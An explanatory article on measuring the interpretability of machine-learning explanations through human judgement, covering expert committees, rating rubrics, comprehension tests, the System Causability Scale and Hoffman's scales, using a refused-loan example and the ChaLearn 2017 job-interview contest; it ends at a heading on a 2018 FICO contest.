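# Measuring interpretability by human judgement: expert committees, rubrics and comprehension tests

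## What interpretability means here and how people can judge it

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its decisions. A model learns from past examples how to turn inputs into outputs, and what it has learned may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed many methods for producing explanations. An explanation is anything a developer or company shows a person to account for a model's behaviour, such as a text, a list of rules or a chart. This research field is called explainable AI, or XAI, and many researchers in it use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. An explanation achieves little unless somebody understands it, so an obvious way to find out whether it works is to ask people.

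### One refusal, three explanations

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how people misread explanations, using the case of a 32-year-old whose loan application is rejected by a bank's model. She has a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and five for every $1,000 in the account, and approves anyone who reaches 120 points. She has 50 + 20 = 70 points.

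The bank could give her a list of weighted inputs, showing that her income contributed 50 points, her balance 20 and her age none. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, similarly gives each input a number for its importance, and it works on models far more complicated than a points table. The bank could also state the short rule that the model refuses anyone who earns $50,000 or less and has less than $14,000 in the account. Or it could give a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, she would have got the loan if she'd had $14,000 in the account. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, proposed this form of explanation, using the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with £45,000. Several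 counterfactuals can be true at once. Under the points table, an income of $100,000 would also have been enough for her to get the loan.

All three are local explanations, meaning that they explain one decision. The points table would be a global explanation, because it covers every applicant. All three local explanations are correct, but the applicant learns different things from each. She cannot work out what to do next from the weighted list alone, because it does not include the pass mark. The counterfactual gives her a target but does not show how the model uses her income.

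### Transparency, ease of understanding and faithfulness

When the bank claims that its model is interpretable, it might mean that people can inspect how the model works, that applicants understand what the bank tells them, or that what the bank tells them is true. These are separate claims, and most of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same.

Transparency is how much an explanation or model reveals about how the model works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the procedure that trained it.

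- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The points table passes, since anyone with a pencil can get to 70.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. "Five points per $1,000 of balance" passes, while an anonymous input called "variable 17" fails however easy the arithmetic.
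- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution. For deep neural networks they have no such guarantee. An applicant will hardly care, but a bank that retrains its model every month might.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, because any kind of model can become too large for a person to simulate. By the standard of simulatability, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead. When a linear model predicts flu, its weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. A reader who treats that weight as the effect of vaccination can get the direction of the effect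 wrong.

Later authors have kept Lipton's terms but changed how they relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, treats the three senses as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems doubtful, because a person can work through a tiny model with anonymous inputs by hand without knowing what any part of it means. There is even less agreement on how to measure these properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes its standard decision trees simulatable by capping their depth, which requires no human reader. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) instead asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and, for decomposability, about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. According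 to the paper, no standard protocol exists for measuring simulatability or decomposability.

Ease of understanding is how readily the intended reader grasps an explanation, whether or not it is true of the model. It depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so the weighted list may be clear to a loan officer but baffle the applicant. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretability, calls comprehensibility "the elephant in the room", hard to define and measure but extremely important to get right.

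Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, worse than having no explanation.

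### How the loan pulls them apart

Suppose the bank replaces its points table with 300 decision trees that vote, and publishes every tree. The model is then fully disclosed but so hard to understand that the applicant still cannot find out why it rejected her application.

Now suppose the bank trains a second model to write refusal letters in the style of its loan officers. The letter gives her low balance as the reason, in one clear sentence, but the scoring model relied on her postcode. Lipton describes a real system with this design, in which a separate network learned to imitate human explanations of a game-playing agent's strategy. He warns that its output may not describe the agent's decisions, however plausible it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that training text generators on human-written explanations rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

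An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the bank trained its model on flawed data, the model may have picked up a nonsensical pattern, and a faithful explanation will then look like nonsense. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a large review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out that a person looking at such an explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A rater may therefore mark an explanation down because it accurately reflects a flawed model.

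Günther and colleagues describe how an explanation can be clear and formally correct but still mislead its reader. The applicant hears that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that more money never hurts her chances (monotonicity) and that small changes, such as being two years older, won't change the decision (stability). Both assumptions hold under the points table but may fail under a complicated model. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), where moving further in the recommended direction turns the approval back into a refusal.

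They call a counterfactual stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, where the model's score *f(x)* is at least the pass mark *t* for every applicant *x* in the box. The applicant cannot tell whether such a box exists or how big it is, so the authors want providers to print its limits on an "explanation card". Their example uses a decision tree that they trained on German credit data. The advice is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 marks, but few people would guess from the counterfactual alone that this remains valid only as long as the applicant does not also open a checking account.

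### Rival definitions

Lipton wrote in 2016 that either everybody agrees on what interpretability means but nobody has managed to write it down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about it have a "quasi-scientific character". He thought the literature pointed to the latter. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017, later titled *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*), Doshi-Velez and Kim found "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. They wrote that researchers mostly relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Little has changed since, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

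Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Many evaluators start from this definition because it centres on the human reader, but it does not specify who that human is or how to tell whether the terms are understandable.

*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), an earlier paper co-written by Been Kim, gives a much narrower definition. It counts a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This can be tested by comparing users' predictions with the model's actual output. *Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, presents this definition alongside one from XAI researcher Tim Miller, who defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision.

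A person can be able to predict a model's decisions without understanding their causes, or the reverse. A clerk who has watched the model refuse every applicant with less than $5,000 can predict the next refusal without knowing what the model does with the balance. An applicant who learns that her balance was the problem understands a cause but might still guess wrongly about her neighbour's application. A study that defines interpretability as prediction gets a clear score but can't make any direct claim about causes. That trade-off is often worthwhile, as long as the researchers acknowledge it.

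### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs explaining when people cannot fully write down what they want from it. Machines that sort post by postal code work well enough without explanations. But a bank may want fair lending and have no complete definition of fairness to give the model, so someone has to look at the model's reasons. The best test of an explanation is then whether it helps the person doing this, and their three levels of evaluation move away from this ideal as cost and difficulty require.

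Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For example, a lawyer might look through loan decisions for signs of discrimination, and the evaluator would count the cases she finds with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much explanations written by people help users with the same task.

In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than lawyers, and the evaluator can control more of the conditions.

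Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher calculates a proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of conditions in a rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model. The number of conditions indicates how easy a rule is to understand only if someone has shown that readers do better with fewer conditions.

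None of the three levels, even the most realistic, tests faithfulness in itself. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

### What committees, rubrics and tests record

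People can judge explanations through three instruments, which a single study may well combine.

An expert committee is a small group of experts that scores explanations on stated criteria, as the jury did in the ChaLearn competition on screening job candidates. In the refused loan example, credit analysts might give their informed opinion of the weighted list by scoring it for transparency and ease of understanding. They can notice that the list omits an input any lender would consider, which a lay reader would miss, but they have to guess whether the applicant would understand it.

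A rubric is a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. The raters who apply it need not be experts. Their scores are still opinions about the explanation, but a 4 out of 5 for clarity refers to a description that other people can read and apply, so an evaluator can check whether two raters mean the same thing by a 4.

Only a comprehension test, a set of questions with right answers, measures what a person learned about the model. The evaluator shows the applicant the rule and asks whether the model would lend to someone with $45,000 and $9,000. If she says no, she has read the rule correctly. An evaluator who relied on ratings would not notice if she was confident but wrong, or right but convinced that she understood nothing.

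Researchers disagree about how much any of these can establish about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because they measure plausibility. They also argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This argument is convincing for a rater who sees only an explanation and a decision, but somewhat less convincing for an engineer who can check the weighted list against the points table.

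Comprehension tests are better suited than ratings for checking faithfulness, because the answer key comes from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the ways of checking whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. But matching decisions do not prove that the reasoning matches. Methods that don't involve people have not settled how to measure faithfulness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, calls measuring it an open problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

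### How often researchers ask people at all

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and read 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing, and 58% reported some quantitative evaluation. Just 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, used domain experts. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

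Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower number in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 XAI papers and preprints from the past decade. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. Three people scored each of these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included a test of their method with humans, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all 18,254.

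| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 312 that introduce a method | 18,254 that match XAI keywords |
| Source | 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | Scopus, past decade |
| How they found human tests | Read every paper | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers |
| Share that tested with people | 22% | 0.7% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how the papers were counted. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, looking for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "trial" or "feedback". Their list omits "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study" and used none of the other phrases. Their larger set also includes papers that proposed no explanation method to test. They concede that the search may be inaccurate but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The 0.7% is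 best taken as a minimum and the 22% as the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences up to 2020, though by either figure most papers reported no test with people.

Suh and colleagues' more telling result may be that 109 papers used the vocabulary of human testing but tested nobody. Some of these papers claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg say readers should not trust such a claim until somebody has verified it. Of the 128 papers that did involve people, 13 did not report how many took part, many used students in place of pilots or doctors, and many relied on little more than a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the method was explainable.

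## Writing the criteria and the rating scale

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, surveyed 12 people about a program that schedules hospital nurses and explains its choices. One explanation was that a nurse called Zelda had 3 February off because, on any other schedule, her first weekly day off would not have been the Saturday she wanted. The other was that Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February because Yanni would have lost her preferred shift.

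Merhout and Inclezan asked 12 people about two explanations, one of Howard's shift and one of Zelda's day off. For each explanation, nine people answered a plain yes to "Does this explanation make sense?", so that question alone didn't distinguish the two. The answers to two more questions did differ. Five people wanted more information about Howard's shift, compared with three for Zelda's day off, and five said they understood Howard's explanation "very well", compared with seven for Zelda's.

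All three questions relied on self-report, so they did not measure what the participants understood. Someone could have answered yes while believing that Howard had asked not to work that day. No participant answered that his explanation failed to make sense, but they had no way to notice a problem with it. According to his explanation, "all possible schedules" with Howard on the day shift would violate a policy. The program had stopped searching after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, so it had not ruled out a schedule that violated no policy.

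### From a vague aim to an item

A judge who says a text "makes sense" could mean that it is easy to read, that it seems complete or that it fits what the judge already believed. For a score to have one meaning, the evaluator has to decide who the reader is, what the judge sees, what the judge assesses under each item and what earns each score.

*An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) tells evaluators to decide on the goal and the audience before they write any questions. It lists nine possible goals, including transparency, trust, persuasiveness and helping users decide faster. An explanation can easily serve one of these goals while undermining another. For example, a bank's letter might persuade an applicant to accept a refusal by leaving out how the bank reached it.

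An item should name the intended reader of the explanation, even when someone else is judging it. A credit analyst asked "Is this explanation clear?" will probably judge whether it is clear to her. Asking "Could an applicant with no training in statistics say why the bank refused her?" at least makes the analyst think about the applicant.

Every judge should see the same material. In what Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral call a verification task, people see an input, an output and one explanation, and rate how satisfied they are with the explanation. In a forced choice, they see several explanations and pick or rank them. A forced choice cannot show whether any explanation is good enough, since a judge may prefer a counterfactual to a weighted list but think both are poor.

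Each item should measure only one thing. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) has an item called "Feature Importance Clarity" that covers both how well a model identifies the inputs behind a prediction and whether clinical experts would expect those inputs. A model that plainly shows it relied on the ward number deserves a high score for the first part and a low one for the second, but the judge can give only one score.

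Finally, the evaluator should describe what earns each score. On a scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", judges have to work out for themselves what a 3 means, so two judges who choose it may mean different things. One of Merhout and Inclezan's answer options, "Yes, but I had to reread it in order to understand it", was better because everyone who chooses it reports the same experience.

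### Hoffman's checklist and satisfaction scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it, and has a separate instrument for each. Goodness is a judgement of the explanation itself, apart from any particular use. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system, as they report after working with it.

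Researchers or domain experts who did not build the system should fill in the Explanation Goodness Checklist. Hoffman and colleagues took its criteria from the literature on explanation. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page from an online toolkit for explainable AI, describes good explanations as plausible, internally consistent, accurate about the thing they explain, clear, focused, suitably detailed and useful to the intended user. An accurate explanation of a flawed model can seem implausible, so judges should score plausibility and accuracy separately. XAITK reports that researchers have evaluated the checklist's validity, but that data on its reliability (whether it gives consistent results) "would be of value".

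The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, and users respond to each with one of five options, from "I agree strongly" to "I disagree strongly". Hoffman and colleagues started with nine statements based on psychological research. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers to mark each one as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring satisfaction. They scored the votes with Lawshe's content validity ratio, which normally counts only "essential" votes, but they also counted "useful" ones. This makes it much easier for a statement to pass, yet the average ratio among respondents with doctorates was 0.43, below the critical value of 0.50 that the paper cites. Among computer scientists it was 0.60.

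The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how closely answers to different items rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. It can be high even if all the items measure the wrong thing. The paper has mentioned no respondents by that point except the 35 researchers, so the figure seems to describe their opinions of the statements, not users' ratings of explanations.

Next, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, which is encouraging, but the reported numbers have problems. The printed test statistic (F = 0.455) does not fit the significance level (p < 0.08), although 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The average of 42.75 is also above the maximum of 40 for eight five-point items, so the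 raters must have used a different version of the scale or a different way of scoring it.

The bad explanations were also sparse, contained irrelevant details and included false statements, so the test cannot separate the effects of these faults. One bad explanation was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up where most earlier hurricanes from the same starting point went. This is easy to follow but wrong, and a reader who knows nothing about forecasting might be quite satisfied with it. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the items seem relevant to researchers and that eight people tended to rate better explanations higher.

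### The System Causability Scale

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019), Holzinger, Carrington and Müller adapted the System Causability Scale (SCS) from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986 about how easy a system is to use. They define causability as how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a specified context. The user, typically a doctor, rates ten statements from 1 to 5, and the evaluator divides the total by 50.

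In their paper's only trial, one doctor in Ottawa rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The trial shows how to calculate a score but cannot validate the scale, and the paper only announces a future evaluation study. Other researchers have used the scale anyway. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), which presents an Italian translation, mentions a study where 11 pathologists rated a tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer.

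The scores are also easy to misread. Since the lowest rating is 1, they run from 0.2 to 1, and a user who is neutral about everything gives a score of 0.6.

The table groups the criteria of the checklist and all the statements of the two questionnaires by subject, in shortened form.

| Subject | Goodness Checklist | Satisfaction Scale | System Causability Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Clear and understandable | I understand how the tool works | I understood it in the context of my work; I needed no support; it helped me understand causality; most people would learn to understand it quickly |
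| Detail | Right amount of detail; clear focus | Enough detail; seems complete | I could change the level of detail; I needed no more references; the data included all relevant known causal factors |
| Truth and consistency | Plausible; internally consistent; accurate about the thing it explains | Shows me how accurate the tool is | I found no inconsistencies between explanations |
| Use | Useful to the intended user | Tells me how to use the tool; useful to my goals; lets me judge when to trust it | I could use it with my own knowledge; it arrived in a timely and efficient manner |
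| Overall | None | Satisfying | None |

Only the checklist covers the explanation's accuracy. The Satisfaction Scale's item on accuracy is about the tool, so an explanation that reports a 95% success rate could earn full marks even if its account of how the tool works is false.

Several SCS items are hard to answer. One item combines two questions in "timely and efficient", and the item on causal factors does the same with "precision and granularity". The item on references is worded negatively, so a user who needed more of them has to disagree that she "did not need" them. Someone who saw only one explanation cannot report inconsistencies between explanations, and a specialist can only guess whether "most people" would learn to understand the explanations.

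On both questionnaires, agreement always counts in the explanation's favour, so a person who agrees with everything gives a perfect score. The System Usability Scale guards against this by including negative statements, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Hoffman and colleagues dropped their one negative statement, about irrelevant details, because many of the researchers found it confusing. A pilot can show whether respondents cope with negative statements. If they don't, a comprehension question would catch careless answers with less risk of confusing careful respondents.

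Evaluators who use the SCS should report every item and not just the total. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) did this for experts and lay people, and so reported a result that a total would have hidden. Explanations slightly raised lay people's scores on the item about understanding causality, while the experts' answers were similar to those of lay people who had seen no explanations.

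*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) provides a better model for building a questionnaire. It piloted and revised a first version, then used factor analysis to see which items grouped together, calculated alpha and compared the answers with quantitative metrics.

### The Explanation Scorecard

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) introduces a later scale with a description for every level. The scale came out of discussions with system developers in a US defence research programme and draws on cognitive theory. Developers or researchers assign a system to one of seven levels according to how well its explanations help users work out for themselves how the model behaves. There is also a null level for systems that offer no help.

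1. The features the model looked at, such as highlighted parts of an image.
2. Examples of cases it got right.
3. Examples of cases it got wrong.
4. The model's reasoning, such as its decision rules.
5. The reasons for its failures.
6. Ways to explore what would change its output, including counterfactuals.
7. Two-way interaction, in which the user's feedback improves the model or its explanations.

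A system gets the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. Three of the paper's authors tested the Scorecard on 34 systems. The first two raters agreed on only about half of them, partly because what counted as a "success" or a "failure" was unclear. After discussions and rewritten definitions, agreement between pairs of raters rose to between 70% and 87%, and a final discussion brought it to 100%. Because the raters reached full agreement through discussion, new raters would have to apply the definitions to new systems to test whether they work without it.

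*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* classifies the SCS as a measure of user satisfaction, which cannot show how deep an explanation goes. The Scorecard's levels do not measure transparency either. For example, the bank's complete points table would be at Level 4 because it is a set of decision rules. The single counterfactual about a balance of $14,000 would probably be at Level 6, although it reveals far less about the model.

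### Why transparency is the hardest criterion

To score transparency, a judge has to compare the explanation with the model. The explanation "Your balance was too low" might reveal everything about a model with one input, or almost nothing about one with 300 inputs. A judge who sees only the explanation cannot tell which is true, and may well score how detailed or technical it looks instead.

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, built a questionnaire to measure how transparent a technology seems to its users, since this affects their trust and satisfaction. That is reasonable to measure, as long as nobody reports the result as a measure of how much the technology reveals.

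For the loan model, the judge needs only the points table. A large neural network has no readable version, but the evaluator can list its inputs and describe how the explanation method works and where it fails. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a card with much of this information for medical devices. The card lists the audience, the task, the method's limitations and test results.

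The card has separate entries for plausibility, measured against what a human expert would point to, and faithfulness (labelled "fidelity"). If a heatmap highlights a lesion on a mammogram, the judge can see that the highlighted area is the right one, but needs the fidelity result to know whether the model used it. A transparency item should offer "cannot tell" as an answer, because judges who lack the material to answer may otherwise choose the middle score.

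Lotfian Delouee and colleagues instead score models from their documentation. Every item starts at 10 and loses a point for each relevant property that the documents do not show. Only one property, whether the model has explainability tools, affects the four interpretability items, including the one for transparency. A model therefore gets the same score on all four, either 10 or 9. They acknowledge that the scores are estimates rather than measurements, but a reader could easily mistake the four scores for four pieces of evidence.

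### Combining criteria into one score

An evaluator who scores several criteria, such as the five that the ChaLearn jury scored, and needs a winner has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose explanation A scores 5 for ease of understanding and 2 for transparency, while B scores 3 for both.

With equal weights, A has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. The SCS also weights its items equally, so a quick response makes up for an explanation that didn't improve causal understanding.

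An evaluator who chooses the weights decides how much each criterion counts. If ease has weight *w* and transparency 1 − *w*, A scores 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 3*w* and B always scores 3, so A wins whenever ease has more than a third of the weight. In a trial of Lotfian Delouee and colleagues' framework on screening for iron deficiency, the two joint winners scored 966 points and a model called MediTab scored 962. MediTab had full marks for privacy but lost 25 points on scalability. Halving the weights for scalability would have put it ahead of both winners. Evaluators should set their weights before they see any scores, then check whether modest changes would alter the ranking.

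The harmonic mean, which a contest in symbolic regression (finding formulas that fit data) used, punishes a low score more heavily. For two scores it is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

- A: 2 / (1/5 + 1/2) = 2.86
- B: 2 / (1/3 + 1/3) = 3

B now scores higher. The harmonic mean suits cases where neither quality is worth much without the other, but the result depends on where the scale starts. If the same five steps were numbered 2 to 6, A would have 6 and 3, B would have 4 and 4, and both harmonic means would be 4. A's arithmetic mean would still be half a point higher.

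Even the arithmetic mean assumes that the steps on a rating scale are equally large. Holzinger and colleagues warn that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be the same size as the others, though their own scale still adds up the ratings.

A minimum threshold avoids most of this arithmetic. If the evaluator requires at least 3 on each criterion, A fails and B passes, regardless of how much better a 3 is than a 2. However, one judge's hesitation between those two scores can decide the outcome, and a threshold does not rank the explanations that pass.

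For most purposes it is best to publish both scores and apply a threshold to each, because there is some evidence that the two qualities do not rise and fall together. In a small study by Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 13 people predicted a classifier's output more accurately with the larger of two decision trees, but took longer. The paper concludes that transparency and understandability "are not always well correlated".

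### A sample rubric

This rubric was invented for the refused-loan example, and nobody has tested it. The reader is an applicant with no training in statistics who wants to know why the bank refused her. The judges are credit analysts, who see her application, the decision and the explanation exactly as she would receive it. They score ease of understanding before opening the points table to score transparency, so that knowing the model does not make the explanation seem clearer than it is. For transparency, they count only what the points table confirms, and they may answer "cannot tell".

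| Score | Ease of understanding | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reader could not say what any part of the explanation means. | It names none of the inputs that affected the decision. |
| 2 | She could repeat some facts from it but could not connect them to the refusal. | It names some of those inputs but not all. |
| 3 | She could give the main reason for the refusal, but only after rereading or looking something up. | It names all of them but not how much each counted. |
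| 4 | She could give the main reason after one reading, though a term or number would remain unclear. | It names all of them and how much each counted, but leaves out other steps in the calculation. |
| 5 | She could put every part into her own words after one reading. | It gives every step, so the judge could repeat the model's calculation for this applicant. |

The weighted list reads "Income: 50 points. Balance: 20 points. Age: 0 points." The applicant could repeat that her income earned more points than her balance, but she could not connect this to the refusal, because she isn't told that 70 points are too few. The list therefore gets 2 for ease of understanding. The points table confirms that the numbers are right and that only income and balance counted. But the list omits the pass mark and how the model converts dollars into points, so it gets 4 for transparency.

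The arithmetic mean of 3 looks acceptable, but the list fails a minimum of 3 for ease. The descriptions also show how to improve the list. If the bank added "You needed 120 points", the applicant could give the main reason after one reading, and the score for ease would rise to 4. Transparency would stay at 4 until the bank also told her how it awards the points.

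## Running an expert committee

The organizer of an expert committee must choose the judges and decide what they see, whether they talk to each other, and how to combine their scores. Three contests show how much these choices can matter. In them, experts judged explanations of job-interview recommendations in 2017, explanations of credit-risk predictions in 2018, and formulas for forecasting COVID-19 in 2022.

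### ChaLearn 2017: a jury from four fields

ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning contests, challenged teams to build models that use a video of about 15 seconds, showing someone talking to a camera, to recommend whether to invite that person to a job interview. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) is the organisers' account of the contest. Teams first competed on how well they predicted the recommendations. They then had to explain each recommendation in words, with optional pictures. Of 72 entrants, only two teams completed both stages.

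The models learned from about 2,500 online workers, who looked at pairs of clips and picked the person they would rather invite. A faithful explanation would therefore describe how a model imitates strangers' first impressions, rather than give the good reasons for hiring someone that a juror might hope to read.

The jurors came from psychological behaviour analysis, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision. This mix makes sense because a recruiter can tell whether a reason is relevant to hiring but may not know whether it describes the model. However, the organisers published only the average over all jurors, so readers can't tell whether the recruiters and psychologists disagreed. A committee from several fields should publish its scores by field, or at least ask judges to score only what they know about.

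No jury could read explanations for thousands of clips, so the organisers picked a sample. For the validation phase, a trial round before the final test, they sorted the clips into ten clusters by interview score and five personality scores, then took the clip closest to the centre of each, according to the rules in ChaLearn's *2017 Looking at People CVPR/IJCNN Coopetition*. Most people in the videos scored near the middle, so ten clips drawn at random might have included nobody whom the workers clearly wanted to invite or reject.

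Clustering also has drawbacks. A cluster of 50 clips counts as much as a cluster of 500, so the average score over the ten clips is not an estimate for the whole collection. The clip at the centre of each cluster is also the most typical, and explanations are more likely to fail on unusual clips. An evaluator could add a few unusual clips, including some that the model got wrong.

ChaLearn also published the file names of the ten clips, so a team could have polished the explanations for those clips by hand. The final phase prevented this by requiring teams to submit explanations for the entire test set, of which the jury scored a small part.

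The jurors scored five criteria from 0 to 5:

- Clarity: is the text understandable and in proper English?
- Explainability: does it give relevant reasons for the hiring decision?
- Soundness: are the reasons rational, and do they seem scientific or related to the behavioural cues that psychologists use?
- Model interpretability: do the explanations help the reader understand how the model works?
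- Creativity: how original are they?

They scored the first three for each clip and the last two once per team, with the help of a video if the team provided one. Soundness largely measures plausibility, since a reason can seem scientific but have nothing to do with what the model calculated.

### Two winners, 0.4 points apart

| Team | Clarity | Explainability | Soundness | Interpretability | Creativity | Mean |
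|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BU-NKU | 4.31 | 3.58 | 3.4 | 3.83 | 2.67 | 3.56 |
| TUD | 3.33 | 3.23 | 3.43 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.16 |

Both teams took first place. BU-NKU, from two Turkish universities, wrote short paragraphs, in one of which it explained that a woman was invited "due to her high apparent agreeableness and non-neuroticism impression". TUD, from Delft University of Technology, produced a long report that covered the model's inputs one at a time. For one speaker, TUD reported that 47 words was at the 62nd percentile and that using more words usually led to a higher score. TUD had picked inputs that it could describe to people without technical training, but the jury rated BU-NKU's paragraphs almost a full point higher for clarity.

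The difference in interpretability is harder to take at face value. TUD's model was a set of linear regressions, and its reports came from the largest coefficients. BU-NKU predicted with an ensemble of decision trees but wrote its explanations using a separate, single tree. TUD's text was therefore arguably closer to the calculation behind its recommendations, yet it scored 2.4 against BU-NKU's 3.83. Perhaps the jurors couldn't understand the coefficients, which would make the low score fair. Or they may have rewarded the text that felt more like an explanation. The organisers would have needed a separate test of faithfulness to tell which.

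Including creativity in the score also makes the result harder to interpret. A contest can reasonably reward creativity, but originality doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down. Without the creativity scores, the means are 3.78 for BU-NKU and 3.10 for TUD, which widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.68.

In their account of the evaluation and its results, Escalante and colleagues give neither the number of jurors nor any measure of how far they agreed. The organisers did check agreement among people labelling the videos. They had 12 people compare the same 100 pairs and found that their choices were more consistent than chance for every personality trait. A similar check on the jury would have taken little extra work, since the jurors had already given their scores.

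The decimals in the average scores suggest how many jurors there were. Each juror presumably gave each team one score for interpretability and one for creativity. If they used whole numbers, BU-NKU's 3.83 and 2.67 fit six jurors, with totals of 23 and 16, while TUD's 2.4 and 3.4 fit five, with totals of 12 and 17. In that case, the two teams did not have exactly the same jurors. This is guesswork, since the jurors may have used half points, and a paper should report the number of jurors so that readers don't have to guess.

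With so few scores, a mean is not very informative. Five jurors who give 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3.4, and so do five who give 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. The first jury thinks the explanations are passable, while the second is split between people who find them excellent and others who find them nearly worthless. An evaluator would want to know why the second jury disagrees before using the method.

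### FICO 2018: judging without the prediction

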